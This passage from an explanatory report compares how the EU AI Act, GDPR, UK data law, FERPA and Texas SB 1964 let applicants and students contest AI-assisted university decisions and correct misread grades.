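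The Act also gives people a right to an explanation if a decision that relies on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The university must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* places this right in a chapter that the amending law did not postpone. But the article that defines high-risk systems is in a postponed section, so the right may not cover any decisions before December 2027.

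This right entitles people to reasons but not to a new decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. An explanation like "the system assessed your academic record" would not do that. Before the Act was adopted, a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questioned how much the right would add if European data protection law already contained one. It concluded that the new right could still be useful.

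### Data protection in the EU and Britain

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Rejecting an applicant would normally have such an effect. Solely automated decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

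Nominal human involvement, the loophole that Green describes, became harder to use in December 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank could say that it didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA could say that it hadn't made the decision.

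The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores applicants for a university, if the admissions committee nearly always follows the scores. It would also weaken Ofqual's argument that its model involved no automated decision-making because teachers and exam boards took part. The court set no figure for how much reliance is too much, so a university that wants to show its committee really decides should record how often, and why, the committee departs from the scores.

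In February 2025 the court also clarified what people can ask to be told about automated decisions. The case concerned a woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract. The court held that the company must explain in understandable terms which of her data it used and how, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

Other parts of the GDPR apply even if a person made the decision. Ana could have a misread grade corrected under Article 16. Article 19 would then require the university to tell everyone it had sent the grade to about the correction, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort. The university would normally have a month to respond to her request. These rights work well for correcting factual errors, but much less well for challenging a committee's opinion of an essay.

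Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 from February 2026. Universities there may now automate significant decisions without consent or a special legal basis, unless the decisions use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. But they must tell people about automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

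These safeguards apply only to decisions without "meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't specify how much time or what evidence would make involvement meaningful. A university that measures which errors its reviewers catch will be better able to say whether their involvement is meaningful.

### Student records and AI in the United States

American students can ask to have their records corrected under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a federal law from 1974. The university must show a student her records within 45 days of her request, and she may ask it to amend anything inaccurate or misleading. If it refuses, she can have a hearing before someone without a direct interest in the outcome. She may present evidence, and the university must give its decision in writing, with reasons. If she loses, she can add a statement to the record, which the university must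 include whenever it discloses the disputed part.

FERPA covers Ana's misread grade once she has enrolled, whether a clerk or an AI misread it. Students can't use it to dispute a judgement. If a professor gave Ana a C and the record shows a D, she can use FERPA, but not if she thinks the C was unfair. FERPA also doesn't cover applicants who never attend, whom an admissions system can harm most. It doesn't require the university to disclose that it used AI, or to send the correction to anyone it had already sent the wrong grade.

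Texas Senate Bill 1964, in force since September 2025, regulates AI in government, including public universities. It applies heightened scrutiny to systems that make, or are a controlling factor in, decisions that significantly affect someone's access to a government service. Its exemptions for procedural and preparatory tasks closely resemble the EU's, so it also leaves out most data extraction. UTHealth Houston's auditors found that seven purchases had not been assessed under these rules. The law requires notices about systems that interact with the public or control such decisions, and a state code of ethics that covers redress. People can complain to the state's attorney general, but the law itself doesn't require a university to reconsider an applicant's case.

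Each of these laws supplies some parts of contestability and leaves out others:

| Law | Notice of AI | Reasons | Someone who can change the result | Correction passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | From December 2027 | Yes, though perhaps not before then | No | No |
| GDPR | For solely automated decisions | For solely automated decisions | For most solely automated decisions; also for wrong data | Yes, for wrong data |
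| UK law since 2026 | If no person is meaningfully involved | If no person is meaningfully involved | If no person is meaningfully involved; also for wrong data | Yes, for wrong data |
| FERPA | No | After a hearing | Yes, for students' records | No |
| Texas SB 1964 | For public-facing or controlling systems | No | No | No |

A university can supply the missing parts itself. For a transcript, it could send the student the extracted table, name a member of staff who can change it, and keep a list of every office and system that receives the data.
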